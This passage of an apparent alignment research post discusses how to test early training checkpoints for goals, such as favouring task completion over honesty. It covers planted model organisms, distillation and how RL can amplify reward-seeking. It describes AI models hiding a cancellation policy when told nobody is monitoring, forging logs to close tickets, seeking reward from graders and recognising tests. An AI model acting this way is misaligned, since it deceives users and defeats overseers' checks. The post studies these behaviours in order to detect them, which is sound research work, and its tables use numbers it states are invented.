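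The evaluator would have to confirm that the student learned these facts and uses them during a task. That could be difficult, since Tang and colleagues' earliest checkpoints had difficulty learning even a favourite animal from documents that stated it openly. If the student is as bad at recognising tests as hoped, putting the facts in the prompt may be enough.

The documents could also damage the skill the student has just learned. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, used synthetic documents to convince models that notices saying "monitoring is off" were true. This often damaged the models' reasoning on alignment tests but barely changed their scores on capability tests. Adding a distillation step on text the model writes itself reduced the damage to an acceptable level. A student would therefore need to retake its competence check, on the ticket task itself,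 after learning from the documents.

Haroen and colleagues also ran controls that researchers could reuse when testing students. They took a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood had trained to seek reward and asked it to sell a subscription with an unpleasant cancellation policy. When told that nobody was monitoring, the model hid the policy from the customer in 9% of runs before it learned from the documents and 33% afterwards. The same documents didn't have this effect on the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, and unrelated documents didn't significantly increase the hiding. After learning from the documents, the reward-seeking model didn't behave worse on unrelated tests, and the share of runs in which it gave honesty as its main reason for disclosing the policy didn't fall significantly.

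These controls make it unlikely that the documents caused most of the dishonesty. They help less when a test finds no misbehavior, because the model may not have learned the belief or the test may have given it too little incentive to misbehave.

### A worked design with invented numbers

Suppose researchers take three checkpoints of one model, saved midway through pretraining, near the end of pretraining, and after midtraining. They also make three teachers from a capable model in another family. One teacher has a planted preference for finishing tasks over telling the truth, one has the opposite preference, and one has neither preference. Making all three from a single model keeps their planning skills and habits similar.

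Each teacher writes plans for the same deliveries and spreadsheet repairs, and the researchers discard any record that mentions tickets or contains dishonesty. For each pairing of checkpoint and teacher, they train five students, stopping each one once it completes 80% of the corrected-log tasks. Every student then gets the ticket whose test has failed, and must either forge the log or leave the ticket open with an honest report.

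The numbers in this table are invented and show how often the students try to forge the log. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses this rate alone, without giving copies of the students opposite beliefs.

| Checkpoint | Finishing teacher | Neutral teacher | Honesty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway through pretraining | – | – | – |
| Near the end of pretraining | 70% | 52% | 30% |
| After midtraining | 80% | 69% | 60% |

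The first row is empty because those students never reached 80% on the corrected-log task.

If the two planted preferences pull students equally far in opposite directions, the teacher effect $t$ is half the difference between the two rates, and the remainder $m$ is their average:

$$t=\frac{r_F-r_H}{2},\qquad m=\frac{r_F+r_H}{2},$$

where $r_F$ is the rate with the finishing teacher and $r_H$ the rate with the honesty teacher. Near the end of pretraining, $t$ is (70 − 30)/2, or 20 points, and $m$ is 50%. After midtraining, $t$ is 10 points and $m$ is 70%. The neutral teacher's students provide a check on the assumption of equal pulls. Their rates of 52% and 69% are close to $m$, so the assumption looks reasonable here.

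The teachers' preferences clearly leaked to the students, since students of the same checkpoint behaved differently depending on their teacher. The effect was smaller at the later checkpoint. It also shrank in log-odds, from 0.85 to 0.49, so the drop isn't only because 80% leaves less room to rise.

It is tempting to conclude that the rest belongs to the checkpoints, and that the model came to favour finishing tasks more strongly between the two. But the lessons themselves may have taught students to value finishing. Let $c$ be the rate at which students would forge the log if the lessons had taught them only to plan, and let $s$ be the amount that the lessons added by changing what they prefer. The researchers can observe only the sum:

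$$m=c+s.$$

Two accounts would produce the same table. If the lessons changed no preferences, $s$ is zero and $c$ rises from 50% to 70%. Alternatively, $c$ may be 40% at both checkpoints, while $s$ rises from 10 points to 30 because the later checkpoint picks up more from the same records. Adding more teachers wouldn't help distinguish these accounts, because every teacher's records end with a finished delivery or a repaired spreadsheet.

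Equal competence doesn't guarantee equal $s$ either, because two students can both score 80% after absorbing very different things from their lessons. The earlier checkpoint probably needs more lessons to reach that score, which might make its $s$ larger than the later one's. In that case, the checkpoints would differ by more than 20 points.

The researchers could write a second set of lessons in which half the tasks turn out to be impossible and the teacher stops and says so. If the later checkpoint's students then forged the log in 55% of runs with the neutral teacher, instead of 69%, the way the lessons end would account for the 14-point difference. But the new lessons may have taught students to give up, just as the old ones may have taught them to finish, so neither 55% nor 69% can be taken as the checkpoint's own rate.

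An honest report takes one step and a forgery takes three, so a student with no preference might nearly always report the failure. The 50% figure therefore doesn't mean the earlier students were indifferent, either. The researchers could measure how often students report the failure without a motive to forge by including tickets that stay open whatever the log says, since forging wouldn't help a student whose only goal is to close tickets.

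Students from the same checkpoint and teacher will also differ by chance. These differences can be small. Højmark and colleagues used heavily overlapping documents to train the same belief into five copies of a small model, and the copies used comprehensions in 82% to 86% of answers. But Dang and colleagues' three students of the file-deleting teacher varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 25 points.

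With $n$ students for each teacher and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between students, the standard error of the difference between the two checkpoints' values of $m$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is 25 points, five students per teacher give a standard error of 11 points, so the 20-point rise is less than two standard errors. For the rise to be three standard errors, each teacher would need 14 students at each checkpoint. Running the same students more times wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between students.

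### Planting a goal before the lessons begin

The test might still miss a preference that the checkpoint has. Researchers can check this by training preferences into it. Before any planning lessons, they would train one copy of the early checkpoint to favour finishing over honesty and another to favour the reverse. A third copy would get the same amount of training on unrelated text. They would confirm that the first two copies had learned their preferences by giving them choices that need no planning, such as whether to complete a short report with "passed" or "failed" when only "passed" closes the ticket.

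All three copies would then take the same lessons from the neutral teacher and get the same ticket. Ideally, whoever runs the test wouldn't know which copy is which. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the copies forge the log in 75%, 25% and 50% of runs, in the order above. The first two had the same teacher and lessons, so the 50-point difference between them must come from a preference that was present before the lessons, survived them and guided the student's plans.

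If the rates were 52%, 48% and 50%, the test would have missed a preference that the researchers knew was there at the start. They could then repeat the simple choices. If the copies no longer differed on those, the lessons had probably erased the planted preferences. If they still differed, the preferences had survived, but either they didn't affect long plans or the ticket was a poor test of them. In each case, a similar result from an ordinary student would not be evidence that its checkpoint lacked a goal.

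Distilling planning skills into a checkpoint is likely to weaken its existing goals somewhat. Højmark and colleagues' models did what their planted authority wanted in 67% to 72% of held-out conflicts before training on the documents about coding style, and in 37% to 46% afterwards, though they still favoured that authority about three times as often as either of the others. Haroen and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning tended to weaken planted reward-seeking. Training on planning would probably change a student model more than training on documents about coding style did.

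The check is also more useful with weak goals than with strong ones, since a real preference may be slight. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a simple way to weaken a planted trait, which is to average the altered weights with the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_0+q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model's weights, and $q$ ranges from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully altered model). They used this to undo side effects of planting the goal, but it could also produce a series of checkpoints with progressively weaker versions of that goal. By running the test on each checkpoint, the evaluator would learn roughly how strong a preference must be for the test to detect it.

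Recovering a planted goal doesn't show how much preference the lessons add, because the lessons may add the same amount to every copy. To find that out, researchers could train both checkpoints in the worked example until each chose finishing and honesty equally often in simple choices. If students made from the later checkpoint still forged the log 20 points more often than students made from the earlier one, the checkpoints' own preferences probably weren't the cause. If the difference disappeared, those preferences would be a much better explanation.

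### How far to trust planted goals

Researchers call models with deliberately planted traits "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of other animals. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 warn that model organisms can be poor substitutes for models whose traits came from ordinary training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with the original model's on the first few tokens of random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent that could see them identified the fine-tuning's broad purpose more than twice as often as one that could only talk to the models. These traces seem to come from overfitting to training examples that all share one subject. Mixing in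 ordinary pretraining text removed most of the trace but sometimes weakened the planted trait.

A planted preference for finishing tasks might influence the model whatever it is reading. It would then probably show up in almost any test involving an unfinished task. A preference that emerged from trillions of tokens of varied text might appear only in certain situations, so a test that easily found the planted one could still miss it.

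Planting can also damage the model in ways the usual checks miss. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. The models' scores for ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining them on the same rules with preference tuning instead of SFT repaired much of this damage. As the models recovered their general abilities, one tool for reading internal activity became better at finding the hidden rules, so the side effects of planting can change how well a test appears to work.

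For a test of goals, the most relevant damage is to the consistency of a model's preferences. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), planting a trait with synthetic documents and SFT made the model's preferences less consistent across scenarios but left its capabilities almost intact, so a competence check wouldn't detect the damage. The decline was much smaller than in earlier models with planted traits, so careful training helps. But a checkpoint with inconsistent preferences might fail the planted-goal check even if the test works well on undamaged checkpoints.

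*AuditBench* (2026) adds that models that freely confess to a planted trait are poor substitutes for models that conceal one. This matters mainly for students from a pre-RL checkpoint, which may be better at concealing traits.

Passing the check can also give false confidence, as happened when Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. They first told models to please one authority above all else, and the test identified that authority in every set-up. They then removed the instruction and compared the o3 checkpoints. The version with documents had shown the gap in the grader's favour growing from the early checkpoint to the late one, but here it didn't grow, and it shrank on many comparisons. The researchers think the models recognised the stated conflict as a test. If the version with documents was right, the prompt-only version found every planted goal but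 failed to rank the models by a tendency they had picked up in training.

An instruction in the prompt is a much cruder way to plant a goal than fine-tuning, but the models that Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned may have had a similar weakness. The researchers say the small amount of training probably taught the models surface patterns rather than deep preferences. They put more weight on results from Redwood's models, which learned to cheat through RL without anyone showing them how.

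A goal planted during pretraining, by spreading relevant text thinly through the whole training mix, would most closely match a checkpoint's own preferences. Researchers could afford to pretrain a model of about a billion weights this way, but a model that small might never learn to find the right log and forge it.

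## Whether goals found early last into the finished model

Suppose students made from a checkpoint near the end of pretraining forge the log, and the researchers conclude from the controls that this checkpoint already favoured finishing tasks over telling the truth. The developers still keep training the checkpoint, and customers get a much later model.

The preference could persist, so that the finished assistant still forges a log when it expects to get away with it. It could also influence later training without surviving in its original form. An assistant that pushes hard to finish will find more ways to pass checks, and if RL rewards some of them, it may come to care about satisfying whatever checks its work. Or later training, such as fine-tuning on thousands of honest reports, could overwrite the preference.

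To tell these apart, researchers need models that differ only in their early training. If the finished models behave alike, later training probably overwrote the early difference. If they still differ in the same way, the early difference persisted. If they differ in a new way, that would suggest the early difference steered what the models learned later.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more, and varied only the text about AI. One model got the ordinary mixture. Another got the mixture after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines. The other two got the ordinary mixture plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI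 faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's.

The models then answered questions in which an AI assistant could take one of two actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

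| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT on about 2 million conversations and the same preference tuning. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, while the model with aligned documents did so on 9%. This is good evidence that a disposition from pretraining can persist through the post-training that many chat models receive.

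The model pretrained on misaligned documents had the worst score before post-training, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Comparing the two models only before post-training would therefore have given the wrong answer about which would end up more dangerous. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

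Text added at the end of training can also matter as much as text spread throughout it. In another run, Tice and colleagues took the ordinary model after midtraining and trained it on a further billion tokens, half of them from aligned documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many aligned documents throughout training. Because this run started from the ordinary model's weights, it and the ordinary model shared every earlier checkpoint, so no test of those checkpoints could have predicted that the two would diverge. Misaligned documents also had a more lasting effect when added late than when spread throughout training.

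These models were too weak for agent work, as an early checkpoint would be before distillation, so the questions measured only which of two written actions a model picks. Tice and colleagues trained one model for each condition, and their post-training did not include reasoning or RL with checkable answers. They also found that aligned documents did not protect a model from emergent misalignment, so a small amount of bad fine-tuning can undo a good disposition from pretraining.

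### When later training replaces a model's opinions

Opinions are easier to track during training than goals, because a model can express them without carrying out a plan. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four base models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at intervals during post-training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

SFT quickly changed the opinions the models expressed. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Bhatia and colleagues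 think WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

Preference tuning usually changed less. Across three methods and three topics, most shifts were between 0 and 13 points, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard data expressed nearly the same opinions, so they provided little signal for favouring one opinion over another. When the researchers built data in which the opinions did differ, preference tuning could change the model's opinions. By the same logic, a preference for finishing tasks might survive preference tuning if none of the comparisons is between an honest failure and a dishonest success.

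In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to remove an opinion once a model has it. They took survey questions that most Democrats answer differently from most Republicans, and fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two sides' answers. Among the answers that matched one side, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99% across the copies. They then trained each copy further on a new mixture.

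A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to an even split. Preference tuning on balanced data left the copies near where they had started, and correcting an extreme preference required data in which a clear majority of answers opposed it. When the last stage was RL, some copies never reached an even split on any mixture.

The original preference was hardest to remove when the stages ran in the order SFT, preference tuning, RL, as in Olmo 3's reasoning models. But the first two stages both taught that preference, so RL had more to undo than the last stage in the shorter sequences. Order also mattered for models that were roughly neutral before their last stage. When that stage used lopsided data, models that ended with preference tuning strongly exaggerated the imbalance, while those that had preference tuning and then RL exaggerated it least.

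Early training can also affect how easily a model's opinion can be changed, even when its final answers look the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues took models that had a Republican preference after two stages of training and altered their weights again. Models that had held the preference since the first stage changed their answers in 20% of cases, compared with 36% for those that had started out neutral. Models whose later training had reversed an earlier preference were also easier to flip. If later training overwrites an early goal, the goal that replaces it might therefore be easier to change.

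A model gives up nothing by answering a survey, so these results may not carry over to goals. They do suggest that a pre-RL checkpoint is a better guide to the finished model than a raw pretraining checkpoint, which still has SFT ahead of it. They also suggest that distillation could change the goals being tested, because training on a teacher's text is a form of SFT, the stage that replaced opinions most easily. Lessons about deliveries would contain no direct arguments for or against honesty, which should limit this effect. On questions that their training data did not cover, the models' opinions moved in the same direction but by less.

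### Why a checkpoint is not a smaller finished model

A checkpoint from 40 billion tokens into pretraining may not be equivalent to the model its developers would have released if they had stopped there. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *EvoLM*. They trained models in complete runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens, and took checkpoints at the same points from a run of 160 billion. They then gave all of them the same short round of SFT.

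On the easiest problems in the MATH dataset, the complete 40-billion-token model had a pass@16 of 18.0%, and the checkpoint had 9.4%. At 20 billion tokens, the figures were 17.9% and 11.4%. The checkpoints scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on general multiple-choice tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

The main reason is that the learning rate was still high when Qi and colleagues saved the checkpoints from the longer run. Developers lower it near the end of a run so that the weights settle. A student made from one of these checkpoints may therefore fail its competence check, even though a finished model trained on the same number of tokens could have passed.

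Before distillation begins, an experimenter could branch off from the main run and train the checkpoint a little longer while lowering the learning rate. This extra training should use the same kind of text the checkpoint had been seeing. Developers often introduce their midtraining mixture at this stage, but the results with aligned documents show how much a small amount of late text can change a model's choices.

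Qi and colleagues measured skills, so we don't know whether an unfinished checkpoint also misrepresents a model's preferences. If it does, the learning rate would cause some of the difference between an early student and a late one, and researchers comparing the two might mistake that difference for a goal that developed during pretraining.

### How an early preference can steer reinforcement learning

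RL can strengthen a preference that nobody meant to reward. Suppose that when the ticket assistant leans towards finishing, it searches more files before giving up. Those runs succeed more often on honest tasks, so RL makes them more likely, strengthening the preference for finishing as well as the habit of searching.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait's average in a population. In a simple version, a share $p$ of the model's runs show the trait. An update multiplies the probability of those runs by $w_1$ and of all others by $w_0$, then rescales the total to 1 by dividing by the average, $\bar w=pw_1+(1-p)w_0$. The share changes by

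$$\Delta p=\frac{p(1-p)(w_1-w_0)}{\bar w}.$$

If $w_1$ is 1.2 and $w_0$ is 1, one update adds 1.8 percentage points to a trait that appears in 10% of runs and 4.5 points to a trait that appears in 50%. A trait that never appears gains nothing, even if it would have been rewarded highly.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* rewarded actions for their quality and made a separate trait correlate with that quality. The trait increased when the correlation was positive and decreased when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched both changes.

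The equation also fits what Liu, Xu and colleagues saw. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and RL has few alternatives to compare. The researchers give a similar explanation for why RL has so little effect after preference tuning, which leaves models very confident in one answer.

Geodesic, the group that carried out the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, uses a toy model to study "rich-get-richer dynamics" in RL, and focuses on the state of a model just before heavy RL begins. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes a process that could produce such dynamics. The model becomes more skilful at a well-rewarded behaviour, and the motivation behind that behaviour grows at the expense of others the model might have acted on. If two motivations started out equally well rewarded, the one the model acted on more often would therefore get more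 practice, earn more reward, and become the stronger of the two.

In that case, a small lead at an early checkpoint could determine which goal the finished model has, and so could the skills the model has during training. Distillation gives the checkpoint planning skills much earlier than ordinary training would, so if researchers then train the distilled checkpoint with RL, it might develop goals that the undistilled model would never develop. The distilled checkpoint is therefore a poor stand-in for the later model in any experiment that continues its training.

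Pretraining might also limit which goals the finished model can have. According to Anthropic's "persona selection model", post-training refines the assistant roughly within the range of human-like characters learned in pretraining. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research, and this account attributes the sabotage to what the model inferred about the kind of person who cheats. If the account is right, the proposed test might find characters that later training could select, without showing which one it will select.

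RL from the same starting model can produce different characters. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran RL 60 times on one Qwen model with 2 billion weights, using the same prompts in the same order. The model rated its own answers from 0 to 9, and these ratings were the reward. Some runs ended with a model that claimed human-like feelings, others with a party loyalist or a model that wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. This was a toy project, and ordinary RL has a standard outside the model that should keep runs closer together. Still, the starting model always identified itself as Qwen, and no one could have predicted from that answer that one of the trained models would call itself the Guardian Angel of China.

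Researchers can't reliably predict even simpler agents' goals from their training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments because there was no principled account of how such agents would behave outside their training.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

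Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring why traits become more common during RL. *Physics of RL*, a separate work based on a toy model, proposes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick, such as editing the log in the ticket system. A general strategy of finding out what the grader checks and satisfying it works in every environment and earns just as much. The general strategy starts one fiftieth as likely as each trick. Each update in an environment multiplies the weights of that environment's trick and the general strategy by 1.05, but only the general strategy's increase carries over to the other environments.

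If all 100 updates happen in one environment, the trick and the general strategy grow by the same factor, so the general strategy stays a fiftieth as likely as the trick. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each environment's trick grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁰ and the general strategy by 1.05¹⁰⁰. The general strategy then grows 1.05⁹⁰, or about 81, times as much as each trick and ends up 1.6 times as likely as any of them.

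This assumes that learning carries over completely between environments. Puria expects it to carry over more when the environments are more similar, which would reduce the advantage. The general strategy would also fall behind if finding out what the grader checks took so much effort that the model failed more tasks.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it starts out very improbable. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

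Seeking reward is only one strategy that works in many RL environments. Most environments reward finishing the task, so varied training might also strengthen a preference for finishing tasks, whether or not the early checkpoint had one. Training would strengthen honesty in the same way if honest reports earned more reward in most environments, but a model gains little from admitting failure if it gets no credit for doing so.

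The evidence from real training runs is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew across o3's RL checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL. Olmo 3's RL was probably less extensive and less varied than o3's, which would fit the hypothesis, but the two models differ in many other ways.

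### What a clean early result cannot rule out

An early test can easily miss a tendency that RL later makes common, so even an accurate result for the checkpoint can be badly misleading about the finished model. Suppose a student seeks reward in one run out of 5,000. An evaluator who watches 200 runs has a 96% chance of seeing no reward-seeking. If each RL update then multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 1.05, it will appear in 78% of runs after 200 updates.

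By the same arithmetic, an alarming result can be irrelevant to the finished model. If a student forges the log in half of its runs because of a preference the checkpoint already had, and each update divides the odds of forgery by 1.05, the rate falls to about 1 in 17,000 after 200 updates. Real training is less regular, and a preference that rarely affects the rewarded tasks might hardly change.

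An early forgery still gives the developers something specific to investigate. They can give every later checkpoint a choice between an honest "failed" and a false "passed" that closes the ticket, and see at which stage the answers change. They can also plant the preference in one copy of the checkpoint, put it and an unaltered copy through the same post-training, and compare the finished models. This comparison needs no new pretraining run. Pretraining took about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of Tice and colleagues' models.

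If the false answers stop, later training may have removed the preference, or the model may have learned to recognise the question as a test. Removal looks more likely if they stop early in SFT, when the model still seems unable to distinguish tests from real use. If they stop late in RL, after the model has started reasoning about graders, the change is harder to trust, and the result from the early checkpoint gives the developers a reason to investigate further.

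If the early test finds no worrying preference, developers have nothing specific to look for in later checkpoints. The student may have lacked such a preference, or the test may have missed it. In either case, RL could create a goal that no earlier checkpoint had, so developers would still need to test the RL checkpoints as thoroughly as if they had never run the early test.
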